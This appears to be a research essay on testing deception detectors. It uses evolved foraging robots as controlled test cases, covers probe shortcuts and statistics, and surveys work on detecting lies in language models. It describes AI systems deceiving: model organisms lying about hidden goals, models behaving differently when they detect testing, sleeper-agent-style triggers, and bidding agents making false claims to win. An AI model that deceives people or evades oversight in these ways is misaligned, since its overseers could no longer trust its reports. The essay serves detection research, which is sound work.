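A detector can score well by picking up anything that usually accompanies deception in the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language-model probes for this problem. In the first dataset, every false answer came from a model told to play someone like a flat-earther, and every true answer came from an ordinary assistant, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognising the instruction. The researchers therefore placed true and false answers after the same instruction, and built three more datasets in which a probe that relied on a suspected shortcut would mislabel the answers. In one, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it.

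Small agents allow the same kind of test, and four groups seem especially useful.

Honest signallers come from the three breeding schemes in which robots gained from each other's success. The test needs both food-markers and poison-markers, and Floreano and colleagues found both in all three schemes, so an experimenter can get them without changing the robots or the arena.

A robot with a faulty sensor can send false signals by mistake. To test this case, the experimenter takes a robot that honestly marks food and alters its floor sensor so that it reads poison as food. The robot then stays on the poison with its light on and attracts others, and all of them lose points. An observer who sees only the arena would probably call this deception. But the robot's floor readings are the same as when it honestly marks food, so a detector that examines the network has a good chance of doing better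 than the behavioural baseline.

Running a detector on silent robots tests whether it needs a signal. The best robots for this test come from lineages that evolved with their lights disabled, because they look for food like the others but cannot signal. Robots that could light up but stay dark at the food, as most did in the final populations of Mitri and colleagues, need a separate label because their silence may be concealment.

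The last group is deceivers that use the opposite code. Where robots have learned that blue light marks poison, a feeding robot could keep others away by lighting up at the food. None of the 20 deceptive lineages in the 2007 experiment did this. An experimenter could take a poison-marking lineage, continue its evolution with unrelated robots selected individually, and see whether such deceivers evolve. If they don't, the experimenter can set the lamp's weights by hand, since there are only ten.

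### A probe that reads the food sensor

A hypothetical case shows why these groups are necessary. In a population of Lausanne-type robots, every robot keeps its blue light off at the food and on everywhere else. Other robots approach blue light, and replays confirm that each use of the light benefits the sender and harms a receiver. The experimenter labels each moment for a robot as "misleading now" if its light is on and as not misleading otherwise.

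Let the food sensor *F* be 1 on the food and 0 elsewhere, ignoring the way the real reading fades, so the label is always 1 − *F*. A probe that puts a negative weight on the food sensor and ignores everything else has an AUROC of 1. It will also score 1 on new lineages that follow the same rule, so testing on other lineages does not reveal the problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this perfect aliasing, where two labels agree on every training example and the data therefore cannot show which one the probe has learned. The probe might also be reading the lamp's output if the experimenter forgot to hide it, because the lamp is on exactly when the food sensor is off.

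The comparison groups separate these possibilities.

| Robot | Deceptive signal? | Probe that reads the food sensor | Probe that reads the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original deceiver, lit away from food** | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| **Original deceiver, dark on food** | No | Correct | Correct |
| **Honest food-marker, lit on food** | No | Correct | False alarm |
| **Honest food-marker, dark elsewhere** | No | False alarm | Correct |
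| **Honest poison-marker, lit on poison** | No | False alarm | False alarm |
| **Robot with its light disabled, away from food** | No | False alarm | Correct |
| **Food-marker with a faulty sensor, lit on poison** | No | Correct | False alarm |
| **Opposite-code deceiver, lit on food** | Yes | Missed | Correct |

The silent robots show the sensor-reading probe's flaw most clearly, because it flags them as misleading others even though they cannot signal. The probe also wrongly flags honest food-markers, but only on their way to the food. If the experimenter scores only the moments when a robot is lit, which is a reasonable choice for a detector of deceptive signals, neither error affects the score. The test set then needs honest poison-markers to reveal the flaw, since the probe flags every one of their signals. On a test set of honest poison-markers and opposite-code deceivers, the probe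 rates every honest example as more deceptive than every deceptive one, and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

Before building any of these groups, an experimenter can get a warning that a probe may be learning its labels by itself instead of reading them from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang suggest training a second probe on labels assigned at random to each type of input, such as each word, and then kept fixed. The network has no reason to represent these labels, so if the second probe does well, it has learned them by itself. The difference between the two probes' scores is called selectivity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this method to a case where a state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts its label. One of its controls shuffles the real labels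 among states at the same position, so a probe that has learned only the position scores as well as before.

For the robots, the experimenter would shuffle labels among moments in the same part of the arena. In the constructed population this changes no labels, because all the moments on the food have one label and all the moments elsewhere have the other, so the selectivity is exactly 0. The probe could therefore be reading the food sensor, though this result doesn't prove that it is.

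With so few inputs, the experimenter can also inspect the probe's weights, or change only the food reading and see whether the score changes. Hidden units make it harder to see whether the score depends on that reading, because several units may each carry part of it. The experimenter would then have to change the reading at the sensor and trace its effect to the probe.

Adding the comparison groups to the training data cannot completely fix the detector for these robots, because a lit robot on the poison has the same floor readings whether it is an honest poison-marker or an original deceiver. The two differ in how receivers interpret blue light, which the robot cannot sense. A fair test across both codes therefore needs senders with some internal record of how receivers respond.

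Even when retraining works, at least one comparison group should stay out of the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that break the shortcuts they had identified, and they note that its perfect scores on the matching tests are unsurprising. They also found that one older probe passed all three shortcut tests on one model but failed badly when true and false answers followed the same instruction. They conclude that there are probably other shortcuts they haven't found.

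### Counting lineages instead of time steps

Suppose a detector has to decide, for each of 20 test lineages, whether its robots signal deceptively, and gets 18 right. Its accuracy is 90%, but with so few cases the true figure could be quite different. A standard 95% interval for a proportion *p* out of *n* cases, the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

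with *z* = 1.96. For *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, this is (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or about 70% to 97%.

Recording more of each lineage hardly narrows the interval. The final generation of 20 lineages contains 20,000 robots, and each spends 12,000 time steps in the arena, giving 240 million moments. Treating these as independent cases would shrink the interval to 90% plus or minus 0.004 percentage points. But robots in one lineage are related, and a robot's situation barely changes from one step to the next. If the detector misclassifies a lineage because of how its robots are wired, it will repeat the mistake millions of times. In their own statistics, Mitri and colleagues avoided treating related robots as independent by averaging the 1,000 robots in each lineage and comparing the 20 averages.

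Small numbers of lineages also limit what a perfect result can show. A detector that gets all 20 right could still have a true accuracy of 84%, and one that raises no false alarms in 20 honest lineages could still have a false alarm rate of 16%. Comparisons between detectors are even less conclusive. If one detector gets 18 lineages right and another gets 15 of those 18, they disagree on three lineages, and all three disagreements would favour the same detector a quarter of the time by chance.

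Using half of the 20 lineages for training widens the interval, because nine correct out of ten gives 60% to 98%. The experimenter can instead train on 19 lineages and test on the one left out, repeating until each lineage has been tested. The training sets overlap, so the 20 results are not fully independent and the interval is only approximate. The better solution is to evolve more lineages, which is practical with agents this small. With 90 correct out of 100, the interval is 83% to 94%. Each comparison group also needs enough lineages, and the opposite-code deceivers may be the hardest to collect.

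### The FAR.AI principles as a checklist

In February 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, invited about 25 researchers to San Francisco to discuss how to detect deception. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they debated and voted on 15 principles for evaluating detectors, and five emerged as clear must-haves. The table compares those five principles and six of the others with what small agents can provide.

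| Principle | Workshop's view | With small agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Establish ground truth** | Must-have | Easy for effects on receivers; not available for intent |
| **Specify the target** | Must-have | Easy, because a written rule assigns every label |
| **Specify the inputs tested** | Must-have | Easy; sometimes the list can be complete |
| **Document key assumptions** | Must-have | Easy to write down, but hard to check beyond the simulator |
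| **Evaluate transfer to new conditions** | Must-have | Easy between lineages, codes and tasks; not to language models |
| **Document what the method measures** | Nice to have | Easier than in a language model, by changing one input at a time |
| **Document known failures** | Nice to have | Easy, since an experimenter can search for them systematically |
| **Document the resources needed** | Nice to have | Easy, but says little about the cost on a large model |
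| **Test models of different capability** | Nice to have | Not satisfied |
| **Balance false alarms and misses** | Disputed | Both rates are easy to measure; the right balance depends on the use |
| **Test robustness to optimisation** | Dropped | Easy to try |

Small agents do best on the principle of documenting what a method actually measures, which participants described as generally very difficult but extremely useful. The food-sensor example would be much harder to analyze in a network with billions of weights.

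Model size is the greatest weakness of small evolved agents as test cases. One group at the workshop thought that a paper testing lie detectors on a model with two billion weights was "likely useless", while others thought that a result on a model with seven billion would still be useful. A Lausanne robot has nearly 70 million times fewer weights than the two-billion-weight model. No score on such a robot will persuade someone who accepts the first group's view, though it is still worth knowing if a detector fails because it reads a sensor.

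Workshop participants were more favourable to simple deception games, such as Liar's Poker, which they rated among the most informative settings because it is clear when a player is deceiving. They proposed testing whether a detector helps someone play such a game. Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, could be the opponent.

Participants voted, with nine of 16 in favour, to drop the principle on optimisation, which concerns what happens when training rewards a system for avoiding the detector. Several argued that this is a major research question and too much to ask of every paper. With evolved agents, the experimenter only has to change the scoring to subtract points whenever the detector flags a robot, then continue the evolution from a saved generation. The senders might become honest, fall silent, or keep misleading others in a way the detector misses. Linear probes look vulnerable to that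 last outcome, because some networks evolved by Bohm and colleagues stored information in encrypted form even though nothing in their task rewarded hiding it.

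## What carries over to large language models and what does not

A detector's score on foraging robots is of little use to a company that wants to monitor a chatbot unless it changes how much the company should trust the detector. A low score can do this under certain conditions, but a high score changes that trust very little.

### When a failure counts

The main argument for small agents, like the one for InterpBench's small transformers, is that a method that fails on a fully understood system should not be trusted on a large language model, where little is known. If a probe meant to detect deception in a robot with 30 weights is actually tracking its food sensor, an experimenter can find the mistake. The same kind of mistake in a language model would probably go unnoticed.

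*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) applies this reasoning to a method that describes a language model's activations in English. One network writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Denamganaï gave these descriptions to a second language model, the judge, which had to pick the true summary of a conversation from alternatives with one or two altered details. This is an easy case because anyone can check the answer against the conversation. For one of the two models tested, the descriptions closed only 12% of the gap between the judge's score without useful evidence and a perfect ranking, while the conversation itself closed at least 92%.

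Denamganaï concludes that failing the easy case "gives no evidence that it will succeed" where nobody can check. The next experiment tested something that can't be checked from the conversation alone, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but judges recovered little of it from the descriptions, so here the method failed on both the easy case and the hard one.

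Some methods rely on properties that only large networks have. Denamganaï's method needs a language model to write the descriptions, so it would not work on a foraging robot. A sparse autoencoder would run on the robot's network, but it would have little to separate in five hidden units. The most complex probe in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) combines activations from six layers and many words, often including the model's answer to a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" The robot's network has too few layers for this probe and does not process words.

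Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose that one in five proposed detectors works on language models. Detectors that work pass a test on small agents 95% of the time, and those that don't work still pass 70% of the time because the test is easy. Among the detectors that fail, the share that work on language models is

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.04

so a failure lowers a detector's chances from 20% to 4%. Now suppose that the working detectors pass only half the time, because many of them rely on something that small agents lack. The share becomes

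0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.29

and failing the test makes a detector look better than it did before.

A method's failure in a small agent is therefore evidence against using it on language models only if the method's assumptions hold in that agent. With a network this small, an experimenter can check most of them. A linear probe, for example, assumes that some weighted sum of the activations separates the two labels. No such sum exists for a bit stored in encrypted form, as in some of the networks evolved by Bohm and colleagues. The probe's failure there is not evidence that it would fail on language models in which the sum does exist. A probe can also fail by tracking the food sensor instead of deception, because its training data let it separate the labels that way. This can happen in a network of any size, and data from language models contain far more shortcuts of this kind.

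Experimenters should list a method's assumptions before they test it. Otherwise, anyone whose method fails can think of some property of large networks that would have made it work.

### Why a pass says little

With the first set of made-up figures, a pass raises the chance that a detector works from 20% to only 25%, because most detectors that don't work also pass.

Small evolved agents are probably an easy test for deception detectors. In a network with five hidden units, everything the hidden layer contributes to the signal passes through those units, and they do little else. A language model's activations also carry the topic, grammar, tone and instructions, any of which may accompany deception in the detector's training data. Success on small agents therefore doesn't show that a detector can ignore these other features.

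Barez and colleagues describe a related problem with proxy models, simpler networks that researchers fit to imitate the computations of a large one. Two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so researchers who find no "deception circuits" in the proxy cannot conclude that the large model has none. A small evolved agent is a much weaker stand-in, because nobody fitted it to imitate a language model.

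A harder test would make a pass more informative. Comparison groups such as silent robots and honest poison-markers remove some of the shortcuts. If they cut the pass rate of detectors that don't work from 70% to 20%, a detector that passed would have a 54% chance of working. But that figure is optimistic, because comparison groups can remove only the shortcuts that exist in the robots' world. For example, a test built on food and poison can't show that a probe mistakes fiction for lying.

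### Three levels of description

Whether a finding about a small agent might apply to a language model depends on the kind of finding. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) analyze AI deception using three levels that David Marr proposed for understanding neural systems, which they illustrate with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry when a sum passes nine. At the implementation level, it has gears or a chip. Two registers can both add prices but use entirely different algorithms and hardware.

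| Level | Questions about deception | What might carry over from small agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Computational** | What counts as deceiving? When does the system deceive and when does it tell the truth? | Definitions |
| **Algorithmic** | How does the system represent the truth, and how does it choose between truth and deception? | Perhaps some strategies |
| **Implementation** | Which units and connections carry out these steps? | Nothing that anyone has a clear reason to expect |

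The functional definition of a deceptive signal does not depend on a network's units or weights, so it applies to a chatbot as well as to a robot, although the payoffs to a chatbot and its user are much harder to measure. Controls and scoring rules also carry over, because they describe the experiment rather than the agent. For instance, counting lineages instead of time steps corresponds to counting independently trained models instead of replies.

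Language-model researchers already use controls with the same logic. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two model organisms that both deny having a hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only that one is lying. Their transcripts have the same structure, so a detector cannot tell them apart from the text alone. Two robots that both light up at the food, one to attract others and the other to keep them away, form a similar pair.

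Strategies may carry over where agents face similar incentives. In Crawford and Sobel's signalling model, a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can send only vague messages. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) found that language-model agents playing hidden impostors mostly hedged and rarely told outright lies. The resemblance may be accidental, though. The paper attributes the hedging to competing pressures from the agents' training, which rewarded both factual accuracy and doing what a task requires, and Crawford and Sobel's senders have no such training.

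There is much less reason to expect circuits to carry over. He and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can perform the same function, so a causal link found in one model may be missing from another. Even closely related models match only in some respects. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads, the components of a transformer's attention layers, that focus on the preceding word. The study covered models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine copies of each size that differed only in their random starting point. The heads emerged at a similar time in all of them, after about a thousand training steps, but their positions in the network varied a good deal more. Someone who claims that two models share a mechanism should therefore specify whether they mean its function,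 its timing, its position or something else.

Directions in activation space can transfer between language models, given a map from one model's activations to the other's. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps of this kind using unlabelled prompts. They used the maps to transfer three tools between 110 pairs of models, including a direction that affects whether a model refuses a request. How well the tools worked after transfer depended on the prompts used to fit the map. They also prove that the method works when the two models' activations correspond linearly on the data it covers.

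This method starts from prompts, which a foraging robot cannot read. An experimenter could describe each of the robot's situations to a language model in words and pair the model's activations with the robot's. But nobody has shown that the two sets of activations would correspond linearly, and most of what a language model represents has no counterpart in a robot with ten sensors.

### What language models have that small agents lack

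A robot's lamp is either on or off, so each signal needs only one label. A chatbot's reply may combine several true claims with a false one and a few vague ones, so people building a detector have to choose which words it reads and how to combine their scores. This choice can decide the result. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on lies that a model with 70 billion weights told without any instruction to lie. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest replies) was 93% for probes that read the words of the reply and 53%, close to guessing, for probes that read only the end of the prompt.

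Role-play lets a language model produce a liar's words without deceiving anyone. Natarajan and colleagues note that standard probes often flag harmless fiction as deceptive, a false alarm that cannot occur with robots. Role-play also affects detectors that rely on questioning the model. Hopkins and colleagues found that models recognised lies better when the question was about another AI than when it was about themselves, and suggest that a model playing a part may avoid breaking character.

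Prompts that change a model's beliefs can mislead both a detector and the people who label its training data. If many of the "lies" in that data are sincere answers given in a changed setting, the detector may learn to recognise the change of setting. Hopkins and colleagues offer this as one possible reason their detectors failed to transfer from factual lies to role-play.

Language models may represent what their listeners believe. He and colleagues include the user's current and predicted beliefs among the things a deception circuit might track. A detector could therefore look for a difference between what a model represents as true and what it predicts the user will believe after its reply. This detector would find nothing on a Lausanne robot, because the robot cannot sense whether others trust blue light, and that failure should not count against the detector. Someone who developed detectors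 only on robots would never learn to use information about listeners' beliefs.

Language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which small agents cannot do. Smith and colleagues are concerned about systems that pretend to be helpful during testing and act differently once in use. Examples collected by testing such systems would lack the behaviour that is most important for a detector to find. Barez and colleagues add that capable models may learn to store information in forms that make a published method less effective.

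An experimenter could imitate part of this problem by giving the robots an extra sensor that is on only during inspections, and subtracting points for misleading lights only then. The robots would probably evolve to behave well under inspection. But this would be a fixed response to one cue, much like a sleeper agent's response to its trigger. A language model might work out from many small details, including some the testers never thought of, that it is in a test.

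### Transfer from one kind of lie to another

A detector that works on one kind of lie in a language model often fails on another kind in the same model, and transferring a detector from a robot to a chatbot should be even harder.

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In some settings the models denied abilities that they had, and in others they gave up a correct answer to agree with the user. The researchers then fine-tuned Google's Gemma models to report whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the models without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help.

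Detectors transferred mostly between kinds of deception that were similar on the surface. Those trained on false denials of a skill with ASCII text also detected deliberately bad chess play, which is another way of faking inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not detect lies told while playing a role.

About a quarter of the labels in this study changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information. The figure was 46% for one lie type, in which a model favours statements it believes are its own. Wrong labels could explain some of the detectors' lower scores on new lie types. They could also have raised the 0.95 score, if the detectors learned to repeat a systematic labelling error.

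Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights. When they prompted the models to lie, every detector tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. They then tested the detectors on their 13 model organisms, which had learned to lie through fine-tuning. For the three detectors that did not read the models' written reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A judge that read the reasoning still reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that same reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

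If lies become easier to detect as models become more capable, an agent with 30 weights may contain nothing for a good detector to find, although this extends the trend far below the smallest model in the study. A small agent's deception also resembles the lies that the detectors missed, in that it always comes from selection or training and never from a prompt.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report the best results so far. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources to detect any statement that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. The transcript or common knowledge is enough to identify the false statements in the training data, for example because a software tool has just reported the opposite. Yet their most complex probe also separated the organism that lied about its hidden goal from the one that honestly denied having it, with an AUROC of 0.995. Cooney and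 colleagues had found probes ineffective in this kind of setting.

It is unclear why these probes generalised when the detectors of Hopkins and colleagues did not. Hollinsworth and colleagues used about 30 times as many training examples, estimated that fewer than 1% of their labels were wrong, and trained probes on activations instead of fine-tuning the model. They found that performance improved with more data, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Activations from small agents could not simply be added to the training data for variety, because a probe takes its input from a fixed set of units in one particular model.

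The probe caught 94% of the lies about the hidden goal and flagged 3% of the honest denials, but if one denial in a thousand were a lie, it would still raise about 32 false alarms for every lie it caught. *AgentDecept* reports a similar difficulty with a probe for false reports by software agents. That probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs.

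### Whether deception has a shared mechanism

A detector trained on some deceptions can recognise others only if the two sets have something in common. Smith and colleagues compare this with interrogation, which works, as far as it does, because people tend to be more stressed when they lie. They argue that written plans played a similar role to stress in the language models of 2025, which struggled to deceive in complicated ways without them. Written plans are becoming a less dependable sign because, as Hollinsworth and colleagues note, models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning.

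A probe would work best if the model had an internal feature that became active whenever it deceived. The worst case is the lookup table that Smith and colleagues imagine, in which the stored lies have nothing in common. No real system could work entirely this way, because a table of replies to every possible input would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

Their chess example is more realistic. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent can learn to expect them. But the program needs no component that represents discovered attacks, because each one may come out of a separate search for the best move. Likewise, a system that searched for the reply that best served its goal could regularly mislead people without any internal sign shared across cases. Smith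 and colleagues doubt that current language models work quite like this, but they think models that reason in internal states instead of words might work similarly.

Luikham provides some evidence that instructed and uninstructed lies partly share a mechanism. One direction in the model's activation space separated instructed lies from honest answers, and another did the same for lies told without instruction. The cosine between the two directions was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two random directions in this model's 8,192-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.011 in magnitude (1/√8,192).

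Luikham also added the direction for instructed fabrication to the model's activations in situations where it rarely made things up. The average fabrication score, which another model assigned on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 6 to 85. This is better evidence than a probe's success because adding the direction changed the model's behaviour. However, probes trained to identify the type of instructed lie recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions.

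This kind of evidence would be hard to obtain from a small agent. With five hidden units, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√5, or 0.45, so a cosine of 0.5 would be close to chance.

*Rift* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a "deception geometry" is largely shared across model families, formats and languages. A probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000. But the models had at most 3.8 billion weights, and all the lies were instructed. The geometry shared across languages might therefore be the model's representation of an instruction to lie.

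Natarajan and colleagues found much less unity across ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Using the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is somewhat too high because the researchers chose the probes after seeing their scores. On one set of lies about known facts, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe built from prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

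Lies in language models thus seem to have something in common, at least when the models are instructed to lie. One plausible source is the training text, which describes lying and honesty in many situations. Evolved robots have not learned from such text, so even if language models had a universal lie feature, that would be no reason to look for one in robots.

### Games between language-model agents

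Games played by language models fall between foraging robots and open conversation. In Among Us, crewmates complete tasks while one or more impostors secretly kill them, and the survivors meet to discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 text-based games with Llama 3.2 agents. They sorted the agents' deceptive remarks into outright falsehood, concealment and equivocation, which means being vague enough to deny a false meaning later. Equivocation was the main type. Deceptive talk increased under social pressure but was not reliably linked to winning.

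These agents resemble a deployed chatbot more than any robot does, because they use ordinary language, address listeners who may doubt them, and can respond to an accusation. The simulator still records every role, movement and vote, so an experimenter can check a claim such as "I was in Storage". But someone has to judge whether a vague remark was deceptive. Outright lies can be labeled with more certainty, but they were rare, and less common than any other kind of deception.

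An experimenter could recover some certainty by treating remarks like the robots' lights, replaying a meeting many times with and without a remark and counting how the votes change. This would show whether the remark helped the impostor and misled the others, though language models are much slower to run than robots with 30 weights. The experimenter would also need to compare deceptive and honest remarks by the same impostor, because each agent's prompt states its role and a probe could otherwise succeed just by recognising impostors.

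In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and schedule. A client, also a language model, chose a winner based on what the bidders said. Afterwards, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote its strategy, a piece of text in its instructions. In the condition that permitted deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after this revision, and it made false claims more often.

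The bidding agents add a commercial setting and strategies that respond to success. Their private profiles make false claims about their abilities fairly easy to identify, but intent is harder to establish. Ying and colleagues define deception as intentionally misleading others, yet GPT-4o assigns the labels by comparing bids with profiles and cannot observe what the bidder intended. They report that its judgments agreed closely with human ones, but people reading the same transcripts cannot observe intent either. GPT-4o also played the client, so if it tends to overlook a kind of exaggeration, it could award contracts to bids that use it and then fail to label them deceptive.

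The agents "evolved" only in a loose sense, since each revised its strategy only once and its weights never changed. They also lied before any revision. In single-round bidding without explicit permission to deceive, every model made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its sessions.

The fixed weights are nevertheless convenient for testing a detector. An experimenter can run the same network on the same scenario with its old and new strategies, and apart from random sampling, any difference in its activations must come from the strategy text. But the new text may tell the agent to exaggerate, and a probe might detect that advice instead of the exaggeration. To tell which, the experimenter could give the agent its new strategy in a scenario where its real abilities already meet every requirement. If the agent then bids honestly and the probe still flags deception, the probe is probably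 responding to the strategy text.
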